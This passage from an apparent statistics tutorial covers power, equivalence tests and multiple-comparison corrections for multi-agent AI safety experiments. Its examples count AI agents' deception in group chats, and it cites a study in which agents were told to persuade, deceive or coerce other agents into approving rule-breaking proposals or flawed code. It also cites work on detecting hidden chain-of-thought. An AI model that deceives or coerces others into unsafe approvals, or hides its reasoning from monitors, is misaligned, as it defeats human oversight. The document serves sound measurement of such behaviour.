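Researchers who use an exaggerated effect to plan their next study will run too few games. Suppose a first experiment finds an effect of 34 points when the true effect is 20. The researchers would calculate that they need about 13 games per arm instead of 34, and their second experiment would have a power of only about 40% (own calculation). The replication would then be more likely to fail than to succeed, even though the effect is real.

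Some researchers calculate power after the experiment by assuming that the true effect equals the observed one. For a given test, this "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values correspond to lower power, so every nonsignificant result seems to come from an underpowered study, whether or not the effect exists. The 31% calculated earlier is useful only if 20 points is an effect researchers would care about regardless of the data. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) avoids this mistake by reporting the power figures from its preregistration instead of recalculating them after the results.

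### Null results and equivalence

A test can find no significant difference even when a real difference exists. In the running example, the t-test on game averages gives a p-value of 0.14, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −7 to 47 points. The chat could have no effect or more than double the rate of deception.

Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, report an unclear result well. They had models build the software through which the models play a set of games, and then revise it twice. Across 27 independent attempts, the revisions raised scores by an average of 2.8 points (95% interval −1.4 to 7.4). The paper describes this as compatible with either no average benefit or a useful gain, and states that the design has 80% power to detect changes of about 6.5 points.

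To show that two arms are practically the same, researchers need an equivalence test. The usual version consists of two one-sided tests, and is known as TOST:

1. Before the experiment, choose a margin, which is the largest difference that would be too small to matter.
2. Test whether the true difference is above the negative margin.
3. Test whether it is below the positive margin.
4. Conclude that the arms are equivalent only if both tests are significant at the 5% level.

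Testing for equivalence with two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the equivalence margins. If only one direction matters, such as a new design being less safe, one of the two tests is enough.

In an equivalence test, noisy data make it harder to conclude that the arms are the same. With a margin of 10 points, the running example could not show equivalence even if both arms had the same observed rate, because the 90% interval would extend 22 points in each direction. If the chat truly had no effect, researchers would need about 140 games per arm to have an 80% chance of establishing equivalence (own calculation). One comparison planned for *What Does a Harness Repair?* was meant to show that one setup was not worse than another by more than a set margin. If the two were equally good, the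 comparison had only 52% power, and 19% after a correction for multiple tests.

An experiment large enough to detect a difference may be too small to establish equivalence. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) planned to compare 288 pairs of saved states from agents' work, with equivalence margins of 5 points. An early draft gave a minimum detectable effect of 4 to 5 points, but the corrected figure was 8 to 10. Establishing equivalence within the 5-point margins would take the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs, so the design can show the direction of its main effects but not that they are negligible.

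Researchers must choose the equivalence margin before they see the data, since any result is "equivalent" within a wide enough margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin that each of its null results would pass, but treats these margins only as bounds on the size of the effect. For one replication, the bound was 0.43 standard deviations, and the paper calls the result inconclusive rather than null. With a large enough sample, a difference can be both statistically significant and equivalent. Gringras (2026) found this in *Safety Under Scaffolding* for a fall of 0.8 points, using a preregistered margin of 2 points.

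The exact bound for games without incidents also applies when two arms never differ. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), two versions of a rule produced the same average result in all 24 matched blocks for one model. If the blocks are independent, up to 12% of such blocks could still show a difference (own calculation).

Large effects in opposite directions can also average out to almost zero. In the scheduling negotiations that Smith and colleagues ran, instructing an agent to persuade changed its average outcome by −0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% interval −0.021 to 0.015). But the outcome fell by 0.50 when Grok 4.20 negotiated with Sonnet 4.6, and rose by 0.315 when Gemini 3.1 negotiated with GPT-5.4 Mini. The data support equivalence on average for this mix of models, but clearly contradict it for those two pairs.

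### A reference band as a test of restored safety

The sepsis experiment by Srinivasan and colleagues had enough runs to establish its main finding. The safety score had a pooled standard deviation of 27 points, so a comparison of two cells with 30 runs each has a minimum detectable effect of about 20 points (own calculation). The gaps between teams and single agents were well above that for Mythos Preview (59 points), Opus 4.7 (36) and Opus 4.6 (35). For Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point, with a 95% interval from teams being about 15 points worse to about 13 points better (own calculation), so the experiment doesn't show that Sonnet teams are as safe as single agents.

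The experiment also tested whether changes to the team could bring its safety back to the level of a single agent. For each model, the researchers ran one agent with the standard instructions and another with two extra sentences about its responsibility for safety. The reference band spans the two agents' average scores and extends to the outer bounds of their 95% confidence intervals. A change to the team succeeds if it brings the team's score into this band. Including the second agent makes sense because several of the changes also add safety instructions to the team's prompts.

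Extending the band to its confidence bounds has an unwanted effect, because the band becomes wider, and easier for a team to land inside, when there are fewer single-agent runs or their scores vary more. The figures in the table are based on a standard deviation of 27 points, 30 team runs, and a band whose lower edge depends on the agent with standard instructions (own calculations).

| Single-agent runs | Distance from the single agent's average to the band's lower edge | Chance that a team truly 10 points less safe reaches the band |
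|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19 points | 80% |
| 30 | 10 points | 50% |
| 100 | 5 points | 20% |

The appendix explains how the researchers calculated the intervals and says they dropped cells with fewer than three usable runs, but it does not discuss this problem. With three single-agent runs and the same standard deviation, the band would extend about 67 points below the average, and even the unmodified Mythos Preview team would fall inside it. But the sepsis experiment had 24 to 49 runs of the standard single agent per model, so the band's lower edge was probably about 8 to 11 points below the average.

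The problem is worse for the score in the worst tenth of runs, which Srinivasan and colleagues judged in the same way. With 30 runs, this score depends on only a few of them. If scores were normally distributed, its confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as that of the average (own calculation). The finding that successful changes also work in the worst runs is therefore less certain than the finding for averages.

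A fixed margin avoids the problem. The most successful change combined a written safety specification with a designated safety lead, an agent responsible for the whole program's safety. The table compares teams that had both with the standard single agent. The last column gives the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound, again assuming a standard deviation of 27 points in every cell (own calculations).

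| Model | Runs, team and single agent | Team's score minus single agent's | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 27; 31 | +25 points | +13 points |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 25; 24 | +18 points | +5 points |
| Opus 4.1 | 38; 49 | +6 points | −4 points |
| Opus 4.6 | 24; 37 | +1 point | −11 points |
| Opus 4.7 | 35; 30 | −7 points | −18 points |

If the researchers had decided in advance that a team may score at most 10 points below a single agent, the combined change would pass for Mythos Preview, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1, and narrowly fail for Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.7, the data are compatible with both full restoration and a remaining gap of up to 18 points. If Opus 4.7 teams with the combined change were exactly as safe as single agents, an experiment would need about 90 runs per cell to have an 80% chance of showing that they are no more than 10 points worse (own calculation).

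## Testing many models on many outcomes

The power calculations above are for one test at the 5% threshold, but a multi-agent study usually runs many tests. The number of comparisons is the number of models times the number of opponents, environments and outcomes. With five models and four outcomes, the running example has 20 comparisons. If each model also faced three opponents in two environments, there would be 120. Comparing the models with one another adds more, since five models form ten pairs and ten models form 45.

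If none of the effects exists and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive in m tests is 1 − 0.95ᵐ. This is 34% for eight tests and 64% for 20. For the 216 tests that Smith and colleagues planned in *Inter-Agent Influence*, it is above 99.99%, with about 11 false positives on average.

In a study of single models, *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) built a score meant to detect hidden step-by-step reasoning. They checked it on simple arithmetic and factual questions, where it should find nothing. One of the eight checks gave a significant result (p = 0.046). Eight independent checks of a valid score would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time. The result disappeared when the researchers ran the model with different software, and it was not significant after correction for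 multiple comparisons.

### Two error rates

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a family of tests. The false discovery rate is the expected share of significant results that are false positives, counted as zero when nothing is significant. If no effect in the family is real, every significant result is false, so the two rates are equal. If many effects are real, the false discovery rate is the more lenient standard. For example, if a study finds 100 significant results and five are false on average, its false discovery rate is about 5%, but its family-wise error rate is close to 100%.

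The false discovery rate is an average over repetitions of the whole study. *Incoherent Values?* (2026), which tests whether language models have consistent preferences, describes a 5% rate as a guarantee that no more than about 5% of the declared results are expected to be false. This guarantee does not apply to any particular list of results. When tests are correlated, false positives tend to occur together, so most studies have none and a few have many.

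### Three corrections applied to one list

Suppose seven of the 20 comparisons in the running example have p-values below 0.05, and the other 13 range from 0.08 to 0.97. The table shows the seven p-values after each of three corrections (own calculations). A result is significant if its adjusted p-value is 0.05 or lower.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
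| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.0026 | 0.052 | 0.049 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 0.0060 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.0110 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| 5 | 0.0120 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| 6 | 0.0300 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.0450 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.13 |

The Bonferroni correction multiplies every p-value by the number of tests, which is the same as lowering the threshold to 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Only the first result passes. Adjusted values above 1 are normally reported as 1, but the uncapped value can be read as an expected count. A table in *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) compares a cancer drug with a placebo on ten patient characteristics, and a p-value of 0.35 becomes 3.5. If the drug and placebo groups differed only by chance, an average of 3.5 of the ten p-values would be 0.35 or smaller.

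Bonferroni works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, here 20 × 0.0025 = 5%. This is true whether or not the tests are independent, so *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026) is wrong to give an assumption of independence as one reason for not using the correction. Correlation between tests usually makes Bonferroni stricter than necessary, which reduces power but does not make the correction invalid.

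Holm's method, published in 1979, starts with the smallest p-value and relaxes the threshold as it goes:

1. Compare the smallest p-value with 0.05/20.
2. If it passes, compare the next with 0.05/19, then the next with 0.05/18, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value that fails. Neither it nor any larger one is significant.

Two results pass. To see why the error rate stays at 5%, suppose 12 of the 20 effects do not exist. When the first false positive occurs, at most eight comparisons have already passed, so the threshold is at most 0.05/12. The probability that any of the p-values for the 12 nonexistent effects is that small is at most 5%. Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never finds fewer results. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) uses it for four benchmarks scored on the same trained models, because it is valid when the tests are correlated.

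The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (1995) controls the false discovery rate. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with k × 0.05/20, finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below that threshold, and counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant. Five results are significant here. The fourth p-value, 0.011, is above its own threshold of 0.010, but it still counts because the fifth, 0.012, is below its threshold of 0.0125.

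This procedure controls the rate when tests are independent and under some forms of positive correlation. A version by Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) allows any correlation, but for 20 tests it divides every threshold by about 3.6. With those stricter thresholds, only the first result on the list would pass (own calculation).

Adding effects that nobody doubts to a family also makes it easier for the doubtful ones to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The threshold for the smallest p-value among ten doubtful comparisons is 0.005 when they are tested alone, but it rises to 0.0275 when researchers add ten obviously real effects (own calculation). The procedure suits a screening study whose positive results will be tested again. Holm's method is better for a few headline claims.

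### Correlated tests and resampling

Tests in a multi-agent experiment are correlated for several reasons. A game with a lot of deception may also have a lot of collusion, so tests of the two outcomes tend to agree. Comparisons can also share data. If three treatments share one baseline and all arms are the same size, any two of the three estimated effects have a correlation of 0.5, because the baseline contributes half the variance of each.

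When no effect exists, three tests that share a baseline produce at least one false positive in about 12.5% of experiments, compared with 14.3% for independent tests. But all three are false positives in 0.3% of experiments, about 25 times as often as with independent tests (own calculations). A baseline that is low by chance makes every treatment look effective, so three significant effects measured against it are not three separate confirmations.

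Shared opponents have a similar effect, since a game between models A and B supplies data for tests of both. Comparing every pair of models also has this effect, even when the models don't play each other. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. The six uncorrected pairwise tests gave at least one false positive 19% of the time, less than the 26% expected from independent tests but almost four times the intended 5%. In real data on six models, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and 3 did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction.

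Resampling methods estimate the correlation from the data and use it to set a less strict threshold. The best known is by Westfall and Young (1993). In the extended running example, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a t-statistic for each of the 20 comparisons.
2. Within each model, shuffle the labels that say which games had the group chat, keeping all four outcomes of a game together.
3. Recalculate the 20 t-statistics and record the largest, ignoring its sign.
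4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. A comparison's adjusted p-value is the share of shuffles in which the largest statistic is at least as large as that comparison's real one.

The method extends the permutation test to a family of tests. If all four outcomes rise and fall together, the largest of the four statistics is hardly larger than any one of them, and the correction is mild. A more powerful version removes the comparisons already found significant and repeats the procedure for the rest, as Holm's method does.

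Researchers must shuffle whole games. Shuffling individual agents treats 160 dependent records per model as independent, which repeats the pseudoreplication in every test. Shuffling each outcome separately destroys the correlation between outcomes that the method is supposed to use. When a game involves two of the tested models, researchers must shuffle it as one unit in the tests for both.

Like any permutation test, this method can give misleading results if the chat changes only how variable the games are. Romano and Wolf (2005) developed a stepwise method that can use the cluster bootstrap instead. Researchers subtract the observed effect from each resampled one, so that the resampled differences show only chance variation. The cluster bootstrap, like other bootstraps, is unreliable with ten games per arm. List, Shaikh and Xu adapted this kind of stepwise method for experimental economics.

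Accounting for the correlation between comparisons may help only a little. When comparing all six pairs of four models, an exact correction requires a p-value below about 0.010, compared with 0.0083 under Bonferroni (own calculation). Arawjo warns against using familiar corrections like Bonferroni when comparisons share the same test items and are strongly dependent. Resampling is worth the effort then.

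### The tests in *Inter-Agent Influence*

Smith and colleagues published one of the largest multi-agent safety experiments in November 2026, with a detailed plan for its many tests. In three environments, one agent asks another to approve something it should reject: a proposal that breaks data protection rules, code with a security flaw, or a report that departs from its preregistered methods. In a fourth, two agents negotiate a meeting time. The researchers told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the second, and compared the results with baseline games that lacked this instruction.

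Six models played the influencing agent and three played the target, making 18 pairs. Across four environments and three kinds of influence, these pairs gave 216 cells. Each cell covered one to three scenarios, with 100 games per arm in each scenario. The three kinds of influence shared baseline games. Each game counted as one observation because it ended in a single decision or negotiated result. A fifth environment, in which one AI researcher tried to redirect another's work, tested only persuasion and was not part of the 216 cells.

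The researchers applied the Bonferroni correction separately at three levels: 3 tests of each kind of influence averaged over the approval environments, 12 tests of each kind in each environment, and 216 tests of single cells. They estimated power with simulations based on a pilot in the data protection environment, and increased the pilot's variation by half in case the other environments were less predictable. The table shows the minimum detectable effects in percentage points, at 80% power and after correction.

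| Estimate | Scenarios | Tests in the family | 100 games per arm | 40 games per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of influence, all pairs, three environments | 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| One environment, all pairs | 3 | 12 | 4 | 5 |
| One environment, all pairs | 2 | 12 | 4–5 | 6 |
| One environment, all pairs | 1 | 12 | 6–7 | 9–10 |
| One cell | 3 | 216 | 13–14 | 22 |
| One cell | 2 | 216 | 17 | 28 |
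| One cell | 1 | 216 | 24–25 | None below 40 |

The sample with 40 games per arm belongs to a second analysis. The main analysis measures the effect of giving an agent the instruction, whether or not it obeys. The second keeps only treatment games in which the agent attempted the assigned kind of influence and broke no other rules. It excludes about 80% of the coercion games in the approval environments, largely because some models refused to make threats. The instruction to coerce raised approval by 5.7 points in the main analysis and 15.0 in the second. The main analysis is more reliable because it compares randomly assigned arms, while the second selects games by what happened in them.

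In the main analysis, deception raised approval by 31.2 points on average and persuasion raised it by 18.9. Of the 150 testable approval cells, 75 showed a significant increase and 7 a significant decrease. The Bonferroni correction limits the expected number of false positives across the whole family of tests to 0.05, so almost all of these 82 results should reflect real differences between the arms.

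A real difference between arms can still come from the experiment's design. Baseline games ended at the target's first decision, but treatment games continued after a rejection, so the target had more chances to approve. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates include this effect. Correcting for multiple tests does not remove this bias, which affects every cell.

The significance stars are corrected for multiple comparisons, but the published 95% intervals are not. In the second analysis, coercion lowered the influencing agent's average score in the scheduling negotiations by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval, from −0.106 to −0.014, excludes zero, but the result has no star. An interval corrected for 12 tests would run from about −0.127 to 0.007 (own calculation). Readers who use the published intervals to decide which effects are real would be making uncorrected tests.

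### The cost of a correction

A stricter threshold requires more games for the same power. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons between models multiplies the required sample by 2.11. The table applies the same formula to other numbers of tests and gives the smallest number of games per arm at which a permutation test could reach the threshold (own calculations).

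| Tests | Bonferroni threshold | Games needed, compared with one test | Minimum games per arm for a permutation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 1.3 times | 5 |
| 12 | 0.0042 | 1.8 times | 6 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 1.9 times | 6 |
| 216 | 0.00023 | 2.6 times | 8 |

The number of games needed per comparison rises slowly with the number of tests. Going from 20 tests to 216 increases it by little more than a third. The minimum number of games for a permutation test is enough only if the results of the two arms do not overlap.

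Even a moderate correction greatly reduces the power of a small experiment. In the running example with ten games per arm, correcting for 20 tests raises the minimum detectable effect from 38 to about 57 points and lowers the power to detect a true effect of 20 points from 31% to about 5% (own calculations).

Researchers can avoid much of this loss of power by running fewer tests. They can choose one primary outcome and average it over models, as Smith and colleagues did for their main results. They can also put the tests in a fixed order before the experiment, run each at the 5% threshold, and stop at the first that is not significant. This procedure needs no further correction, because a false positive can occur only if the first test of a nonexistent effect is significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. However, if an early test misses a real effect by chance, none of the later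 tests can be run.

### What counts as a family

Deciding which tests belong together takes judgment, but a sensible rule is to group the tests that could each support the same claim. If researchers would announce that "group chats make AI agents less safe" after a significant result for any model on any outcome, all 20 comparisons form one family. A claim about deception in one particular model, if planned in advance, rests on one test.

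Gullstrand Heander and colleagues followed this reasoning in their study of code review. They put 42 exploratory tests on three models into a single Benjamini–Hochberg family, because a family's size should reflect the number of claims a paper makes. They kept the preregistered main tests outside it. *Incoherent Values?* instead corrects separately within each model. That is reasonable for a reader interested in one model, but if there were ten models with independent results and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive in the study would be about 40% (own calculation).

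Many studies divide their tests by importance. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), a paper on how software interfaces affect AI agents, applies Holm's method to seven primary comparisons and Benjamini–Hochberg to comparisons within individual models. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) groups its tests into a primary and a secondary family, one for each way of measuring the agents' replies, and claims to control the paper-wide error rate only in the primary family. It also leaves out comparisons in which fewer than 20 matched pairs gave different results in the two conditions. This reduces the number of tests without favoring either condition, because the number of pairs that differ does not show which condition did better.

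A claim that requires every test to succeed needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Suppose researchers want to show that the group chat is safe on all four outcomes, and run an equivalence test for each at the 5% level. If the chat is unsafe on even one outcome, that test has at most a 5% chance of passing, so the overall claim does too. However, requiring all four tests to pass reduces power. If each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, all four pass only 41% of the time (own calculation).

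### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected corrections altogether in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). He argued that they reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. He also objected to their premise, the "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains everything in the data. Empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws, so he thought scientists should explore leads that may turn out to be wrong rather than penalize themselves for looking.

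Perneger also objected, in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* (1998), that the interpretation of a finding should not depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. He recommended that they simply describe which tests they ran and why. In *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons* (1998), Savitz and Olshan agreed with a critic that researchers should rarely use hypothesis tests, but disagreed that p-values need adjusting.

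Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, answered these arguments. Bonferroni and Holm limit false positives even when most of the tested effects are real, so they do not depend on the universal null hypothesis. Without correction, two nonexistent effects are enough to nearly double the error rate. The proper way to avoid missing real effects is to collect more data. Replacing p-values with confidence intervals does not solve the problem, because a reader who picks the most striking of 20 intervals has still made a selection.

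Perneger's objection is right about a single hypothesis that researchers chose in advance. Testing four other models does not weaken the evidence that a group chat makes one model deceptive. But the objection is wrong about a result that researchers emphasize because it was the most extreme of 20, since the most extreme of 20 results usually looks impressive even when all of them are due to chance.

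Critics also say the choice of family is arbitrary, since one could just as well correct for every test in a scientist's career. Frane replies that the choice is "somewhat subjective, but not completely arbitrary", like the choice of a sample size, and that treating each test in isolation is also an extreme choice.

He also found no scientific basis for the common belief that planned tests need no correction. *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* relies partly on that belief. Four of its 23 comparisons have uncorrected p-values below 0.05. The paper places the p-value of 0.003 at the Benjamini–Hochberg boundary and the other three just above it. The strictest threshold for 23 tests is 0.0022, so the evidence for each effect is weaker than the uncorrected p-values suggest.

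### Multilevel models as an alternative

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, reject the usual corrections for a different reason. In social science, they argue, effects are almost never exactly zero, so false positives in the strict sense hardly occur. The more serious mistakes are getting the sign of an effect wrong or badly misjudging its size. They propose estimating all the effects together in a multilevel model, which treats them as draws from a common distribution and pulls each estimate toward the average:

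adjusted estimate = average effect + w × (own estimate − average effect)

w = τ²/(τ² + SE²)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true effects across models, and SE is the standard error of one model's estimate. The noisier an estimate is, the more it moves toward the average.

Suppose the group chat raises deception by 10 points in the average model, and the true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 10 points. One model shows a rise of 40 points, with the running example's standard error of 12.9. Then w is 0.38, and the adjusted estimate is 21 points, with a 95% interval from about 6 to 37. A Bonferroni correction for five models would leave the estimate at 40 points and widen the interval to 7 to 73 (own calculations, treating the average and τ as known).

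Gelman and colleagues tested the idea on data modeled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, with simulated true effects that differed only slightly between schools. They compared all 28 pairs of schools in each of 1,000 simulated studies. Ordinary estimates gave at least one significant difference in 47% of the studies, and only 63% of the significant differences had the correct sign. The multilevel model gave at least one significant difference in 5% of the studies, and 89% of those differences had the correct sign.

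In real data from an eight-site program for premature infants, the treatment effect was significant at seven sites without correction, six with Benjamini–Hochberg and five with Bonferroni. When Gelman and colleagues split the infants by birth weight, the multilevel estimates showed clear effects at every site for the heavier group, whereas four of the eight Bonferroni intervals included zero. Partial pooling can therefore give more power than a correction when results are consistent across groups.

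The method assumes that researchers have no reason, before seeing the data, to expect one effect to be larger than another. This assumption may be acceptable for similar models in the same game, but it is doubtful for outcomes as different as deception and missed safety checks. Gelman and colleagues themselves would not treat 120 combinations of outcomes, treatments and population groups as interchangeable. With only three or five models, the data also provide little information about τ, so the result depends heavily on the assumed distribution.

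If one model is dangerous and the others are not, a simple multilevel model pulls the dangerous one's estimate toward those of the harmless majority. A distribution with heavier tails reduces this effect, and publishing the unadjusted estimates lets readers see the outlier. *Inter-Agent Influence* suits partial pooling better than the running example because it has 18 pairs of models in each environment, which is enough to estimate how much the effects vary.

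### When a missed hazard costs more than a false alarm

Rothman's concern about missed findings seems especially strong in safety research. A false alarm may add a few weeks of testing, while a missed hazard may reach millions of users. On this view, researchers should not correct for multiple tests, because doing so makes hazards harder to detect.

Because missing a hazard is worse than raising a false alarm, researchers have good reason to accept a higher error rate, but that rate should not depend on how many tests they run. They can state in advance that they accept a family-wise error rate of 20%, for example, if they consider missed hazards that much worse. They should also report every estimate with its interval, including those that are not significant after correction.

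A two-stage design detects hazards while limiting false alarms in the literature. Researchers first test every cell at the uncorrected 5% threshold. They then retest the significant cells with new games, correcting only for the number of repeated tests. Suppose 10 of 216 cells contain a real hazard, and the researchers want an 80% chance of confirming each one. The first stage would flag about 19 cells, roughly half of them false alarms. Both stages together would take about 40% fewer games than a single experiment corrected for 216 tests (own calculation).

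When researchers test a safeguard rather than a hazard, a false positive does more harm than a false negative. Srinivasan and colleagues compared 12 changes to a team of agents on several models to see which made the team safer. A false positive in such a test means that developers adopt a measure that does not work and trust a system they should not. The reasoning for leaving hazard tests uncorrected therefore also supports correcting safeguard tests strictly.

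### Tests that nobody reports

Corrections for multiple comparisons work only if researchers count every test they ran, including those they leave out of the paper. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing metrics before a study of bias in language models, because reporting only the metrics that show significant differences produces false positives.

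Unreported tests can be informal. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey analysis that found more daughters among very attractive parents, with a p-value of 0.015. The survey rated attractiveness on a five-point scale in several waves, and by their count, the researcher could have made 20 equally natural comparisons. The p-value is above the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests, which is 0.0025. Even Gelman and colleagues concede that a classical correction "may not be such a bad idea" here, because real differences in sex ratios are tiny.

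Multi-agent experiments offer many such choices. Researchers can count an agent as deceptive after one false statement or only after several, include or exclude games that ended early, and use different language models to judge the transcripts. Three definitions, two exclusion rules and four judges give 24 versions of one test. These versions are correlated, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than for 24 independent tests, but nobody can work out how much lower without the full list of versions. Frane points out that when researchers have planned no specific tests, the number of potential tests may be impossible to determine, and no meaningful correction exists.

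Stopping early is another hidden form of multiple testing. Because games are slow and expensive, researchers may check the results as they arrive. If they test after 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 games per arm and stop as soon as the p-value is below 0.05, the false positive rate is about 14% (own calculation). They can avoid this by fixing the number of games in advance or using a stricter threshold at each check.

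### Significant for one model but not for another

A significant effect in model A and a nonsignificant one in model B do not show that the models differ, although studies of several models often report such results and readers draw that conclusion. Suppose the group chat raises deception by 30 points in model A and 15 points in model B, each with a standard error of 12.9. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.26, but the difference between the two effects is 15 points with a standard error of 18.2, which gives a p-value of 0.42. If the true effect were 20 points in both models, exactly one effect would be significant in 43% of experiments with ten games per arm (own calculations). Gelman and Stern described this mistake in a 2006 paper titled *The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant*.

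A non-significant effect can be larger than a significant one. In the second analysis by Smith and colleagues, persuasion by Claude Opus 4.6 raised GPT-5.4 Mini's approval of proposals that broke data protection rules by 20 points, which was significant after correction. Persuasion by Kimi K2.6 raised it by 44 points, but this effect was not significant because fewer games passed the filter and the standard error was more than three times as large. A direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.20 (own calculation), so the data do not show which model is more persuasive.

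The same caution applies to the questionnaire experiment by Zheng and colleagues, in which conversation had a significant effect on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash but not on GPT-4.1-mini. To show that two models respond differently, researchers have to test the difference between the effects on them, known as an interaction. That difference has twice the variance of a single effect, so detecting it takes twice as many games per arm for each model as detecting a single effect of the same size. With ten games per arm, the running example could reliably detect only a difference of more than 50 points (own calculation). *Callability Is Not Operability* tests interactions on only eight groups of tasks, and uses the results to interpret its main results rather than as confirmed findings.

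## Generalising to new scenarios and new models

Most of the standard errors calculated so far measure how much a result would vary if researchers reran the same scenarios with the same models. Readers often also take the result as evidence about other scenarios and other models. Claims about reruns, other scenarios and other models are separate, and each has its own independent unit.

| Claim | Independent unit | Units in the running example |
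|---|---|---|
| The group chat raises deception in this scenario | Game | 20 |
| It raises deception in scenarios of this kind | Scenario | 1 |
| It raises deception in models of this kind | Model, or developer if its models behave alike | 1 |

### Fixed and random scenarios

An analysis with fixed scenarios treats the scenarios in the experiment as the only ones of interest. An analysis with random scenarios treats them as draws from a larger population, so it also allows for how much the effect differs from one scenario to the next. Suppose researchers run S scenarios, with k games per arm in each. If τ is the standard deviation of the true effect across scenarios, and s is the standard deviation of game results within one arm of one scenario, then:

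variance of the average effect = τ²/S + 2s²/(S × k)

With fixed scenarios, only the second term counts. Replaying a scenario increases k, which shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first unchanged. The table uses the running example's standard deviation of 29 points between games and an assumed standard deviation of 15 points between scenarios for the chat's effect (own calculations).

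| Scenarios | Games per arm in each | Standard error for these scenarios | Standard error for scenarios of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 10 | 1 | 12.9 points | 13.7 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.3 points | 4.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.3 points | 2.0 points |

Running a thousand games per arm in one scenario measures the effect in that scenario very precisely but provides almost no information about others. The researchers couldn't calculate the 15.1 from those games, because a single scenario provides no estimate of τ. Spreading the same number of games over more scenarios keeps the same precision for the scenarios tested and greatly improves it for new ones.

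*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) uses a term from psychology, the "fixed-effect fallacy", for the mistake of treating sampled material as if it were fixed. The mistake gets worse with more data. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less often as the number of test items grew, because they left out sources of variance that more items do not reduce.

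Messing's variance formula is a longer version of the one above. It has a separate term for each source of variation, such as test items, prompt wordings or the models that judge the answers, and each term shrinks only when researchers sample more from that source. On a safety benchmark, using three wordings and three judges instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

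### Teams against a single coordinator

*Worse Together*, which Paliskara and colleagues published in October 2026, covers more scenarios than most multi-agent studies. They asked whether people are worse off when each has their own agent than when a single coordinator agent serves everyone. They also compared "silent" teams, whose agents could not message each other, with teams whose agents could.

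The 77 scenarios belong to four environments. In the API key environment, researchers' agents share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the merge queue, programmers' agents try to get their fixes into a release before a deadline. In the clinic, patients' agents book urgent appointments in a full calendar, and someone has to rebook every patient they displace. In the personal assistant environment, agents arrange a group meal or trip, and one user has a special request, such as ordering only a side dish.

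The table shows results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The team that could send messages is listed first and the coordinator second. Scores are shares of the best achievable outcome.

| Environment | Scenarios | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 25 | 30%; 64% | 12%; 32% |
| Merge queue | 3 | 81%; 92% | 78%; 93% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 12 | 71%; 83% | 85%; 89% |
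| Clinic, facts scattered over several calls | 12 | 70%; 85% | 45%; 60% |
| Personal assistant | 25 | 44%; 88% | 37%; 75% |

Paliskara and colleagues tested up to three more models in each environment except the merge queue. In the clinic, the gap ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-5.6-terra with all facts in one call to 36 points for GPT-5.6-sol with scattered facts.

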